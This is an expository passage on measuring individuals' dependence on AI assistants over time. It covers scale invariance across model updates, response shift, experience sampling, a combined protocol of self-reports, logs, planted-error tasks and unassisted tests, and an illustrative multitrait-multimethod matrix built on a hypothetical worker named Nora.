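In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call for more evidence on predictive validity, invariance and sensitivity to change. These are serious gaps for tracking an individual. No AI dependence scale has been shown to keep its meaning from one year to the next, or to produce higher scores when a person becomes more dependent. Nor is there good evidence that a rising score predicts worse unassisted performance, weaker independent judgment or failed attempts to stop.

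### When the assistant changes between surveys

An item's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. The GAI Dependence Scale includes "I often copy the content generated by GAI without any changes". Agreeing suggests carelessness if the assistant makes frequent mistakes, but if a later version makes very few, a user may agree because she reads every draft and finds little to correct. Her dependence score would then rise because of a software update.

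LLM-D12 asks people about the language model they use most often, so the same person might answer about ChatGPT in March and Gemini in September. Its developers also let researchers update the examples of models in the instructions, which keeps the questionnaire current but changes what respondents have in mind. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* could not compare frequency of use across the year because the first surveys asked about five AI platforms and the last about 13, with different answer options. The researchers say they can't separate changes in the systems from changes in the people using them.

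The item that Coşkun Aslan and colleagues dropped may be another example. It was about using the language model solely as a tool, and they suggest it failed because people now find it hard to separate an assistant's practical and social roles. The item was also reverse-scored, which is at least as likely a reason. Either way, their advice to recheck the scale as the technology changes is sensible.

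Assistants can also gain uses that a scale doesn't cover. Verí points out that people now have to supervise assistants that carry out tasks, including deciding how much access to give them and when to stop them. The review found no validated test for individuals that covers all of these decisions. If Nora started letting her assistant send emails without asking her, a questionnaire about chatbot use might record no change.

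A new model release can change users' scores, but researchers can limit this problem by recording which model each person uses and surveying a comparison group at the same time. If other users' scores rise by five points after a release and one participant's score rises by six, most of that participant's increase is probably not specific to them. Tests taken without the assistant avoid this problem.

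### When people's standards shift

Nora's standards may also change, which psychologists call response shift. The one-year study of work engagement used the item "I rely too much on AI". Suppose that in January Nora has the assistant draft three of every ten briefings while her colleagues hand over one. She feels she relies on it too much and answers 4 out of 5. By December she hands over six, twice as many as before, but her colleagues hand over seven, so her answer falls to 3.

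People may already judge dependence by standards that existing scales don't capture. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four said they were dependent, but as a group they did not score as dependent on existing measures. Participants described dependence as a combination of chronic use, a wish for efficiency, and delegation. If people call themselves dependent partly because they use AI more than seems normal, the same behavior will worry them less once it becomes common.

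To detect a shift in Nora's standards, researchers can ask her in December to rate both her present reliance and, by her current standards, her reliance the previous January. Suppose she gives December a 3 and January a 2, although she gave January a 4 at the time. Her standards have probably changed, and by her December standards her reliance has risen. This method depends on her memory of January, so it can't confirm the shift on its own.

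A survey can check whether a respondent's standards have changed by having her rate the same short description of an imaginary colleague each time. If she gives the description a 4 in January and a 2 in December, her standards have probably changed, since the description hasn't. Questions about specific behavior also help, because changing standards affect the answer to "How many of your last five summaries did you check against the original?" less than the answer to a question about relying on AI "too much."

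### Asking short questions during the day

In experience sampling, people answer a few short questions on their phone several times a day. Nora might get a message asking whether she has used the assistant in the past hour, whether she formed her own view first, and whether she had wanted to do the task without it. She only has to remember the past hour instead of guessing what a typical week is like.

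Asking questions often also compensates for the noise in single items. In the retest of the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, agreement for individual items was as low as 0.44 after one week and 0.36 after two. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues suggest that researchers could use single LLM-D12 items to compare specific behaviors across measurements, but those figures are a reason for caution unless people answer the items many times.

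Even a week of answers gives only a rough estimate. Suppose Nora answers 18 questions in a week and says she formed her own view first on 12 occasions, or 67 percent. The margin of error is about 22 percentage points, or about 31 when comparing two such weeks. Comparing two four-week periods reduces the margin to about 15 points. These figures assume that her answers are independent, but answers from the same busy day will resemble one another, so the real margins are probably wider.

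Experience sampling only partly solves the problem. Nora is most likely to ignore the questions when she is rushed, which may also be when she relies on the assistant most. Being asked regularly about forming her own view could also lead her to form one more often. She still can't report mistakes she didn't notice.

### A combined protocol

He and colleagues recommend combining self-reports with task performance, usage logs and evidence of how people verify AI output. Reports by people who know the user would add another perspective. The table shows how well five measures could cover the three parts of autonomy loss:

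| Measure | Ability without the assistant | Independent judgment | Freedom to stop | Cost | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief self-report | Weak | Partial: whether she forms a view first | Good for her wishes and reasons | Low | Low to moderate |
| Logged use | None | Partial: how often she asks for a verdict | Good during a planned break | Moderate | High if researchers read the messages |
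| Tasks with planted errors | Partial: whether she can spot mistakes | Partial: whether she accepts false claims | None | High | Low in exercises, high in real work |
| Unassisted tests | Strong | Partial: only if she must defend a view | None | High | Low |
| Reports by people who know her | Partial | Partial | Partial | Low | High, because others learn about her use |

The self-report part should be a few concrete questions, answered several times a day for one month in every six. Only these answers show whether Nora wanted to use the assistant less. They shouldn't replace the tests, because people's ratings of their own skills can be almost unrelated to what they can do. Verí combined three studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a test of it, and found an average correlation of 0.055. All three came from one research program, so the correlation could differ for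 other skills or questionnaires.

Logs are most informative when they include what the person does after the assistant answers. *RelianceScope* (2026) describes a study that classified both the chats and the code edits of students in a web programming course. To do the same for Nora, researchers would need the edits to her briefings as well as her messages. If she agreed to go without the assistant for a week, timestamps alone would show whether she went back to it, and researchers could ask her a short question to find out why.

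Behavioral measures are noisy too. If Nora misses 4 of 10 planted errors in spring and 7 of 10 in autumn, chance could easily explain the difference. A rise from 12 of 30 to 21 of 30 would be much more convincing, but with that many errors she might guess what the researchers were doing. They could spread the errors over several months to make this less likely, and use prepared exercises to keep false figures out of real briefings.

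In the unassisted tests, Nora and people using the assistant less would write summaries from new documents. Nora should also write and explain her opinion on a disputed estimate before seeing the assistant's view. Two tests at each end of the year would give a better estimate than one, since a single bad day could look like a lost skill.

A colleague could say whether Nora still offers opinions in meetings before consulting the assistant. Milton and colleagues asked their respondents about other people they considered dependent, and some described specific behavior. As an easier substitute, *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* asks users whether people around them have commented that they can't work or think without AI. But users still have to remember such comments and be willing to report them. Asking the colleague directly would avoid that problem, though she would see only what Nora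 does at work, and her standards could shift along with everyone else's.

Researchers should not combine these results into one score. Verí proposes a set of workplace tests in which a good result in one area can't make up for a failure in another, although nobody has validated it yet. The same rule makes sense here, so if Lena keeps returning to her chatbot against her own wishes, a well-written summary shouldn't make up for it.

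Suppose that after a year Nora's dependence score has risen by 6 points, less than the 12.4 needed to indicate change. Her unassisted summaries are as good as before, but she now asks the assistant for a verdict before writing anything in 15 of 20 disputed cases, up from 5, and a colleague says she rarely offers an opinion first. This is not evidence of lost ability, but it is a reason to examine her judgment more closely. The next step would be to give her new disputed estimates without the assistant and see whether she can still form and defend a view. If she can, she may have changed her habits to save time.

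The protocol would be expensive and involve a lot of surveillance. He and colleagues recommend monitoring students' AI use only when they consent and have clear privacy protections. An employee can't easily refuse her employer, so independent researchers should hold Nora's data, let her see it, and give the employer only group results. They could start with self-reports and unassisted tests and add logs only if those raised a concern, although this approach would miss people who perform well and don't notice a problem.

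### Shared construct or shared method

When two measures agree, they may be measuring the same thing, or they may be affected by the same source of error. A multitrait-multimethod matrix helps to tell these apart by measuring at least two attributes in at least two ways. Suppose 300 volunteers follow the protocol for a year. The researchers calculate how much each person's ability and independent judgment declined, first from questionnaires and then from tasks. These are invented correlations between the changes:

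| | Self-report: ability | Self-report: judgment | Tasks: ability | Tasks: judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: ability | – | | | |
| Self-report: judgment | 0.65 | – | | |
| Tasks: ability | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | |
| Tasks: judgment | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | – |

The two questionnaires correlate at 0.65, although one is about ability and the other about judgment. This seems to reflect their shared self-report method more than a shared decline in ability and judgment. For example, people who had read alarming articles about AI during the year might have reported a decline in everything. If ability and judgment did decline together, the two task measures should also correlate strongly, but they correlate at only 0.25. Each questionnaire also correlates at just 0.15 with the task measure of the same construct.

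If the questionnaires worked well, self-reported ability and self-reported judgment might each correlate at 0.50 with the matching test, but at only 0.30 with each other. Changes in self-reported ability would then be a better guide to tested ability than to self-reported judgment.

The researchers should use change scores in the matrix because a scale can rank people correctly in January and still miss how they change by December. Change scores are noisier than single scores, so even good measures may correlate only modestly. Low agreement between the questionnaires and the tasks wouldn't show which method is at fault, since the tasks might be too easy or cover the wrong skills. Colleagues' reports could help identify the weaker method. If they correlated at 0.45 with the tasks and 0.10 with the questionnaires, the questionnaires would be the more likely problem.
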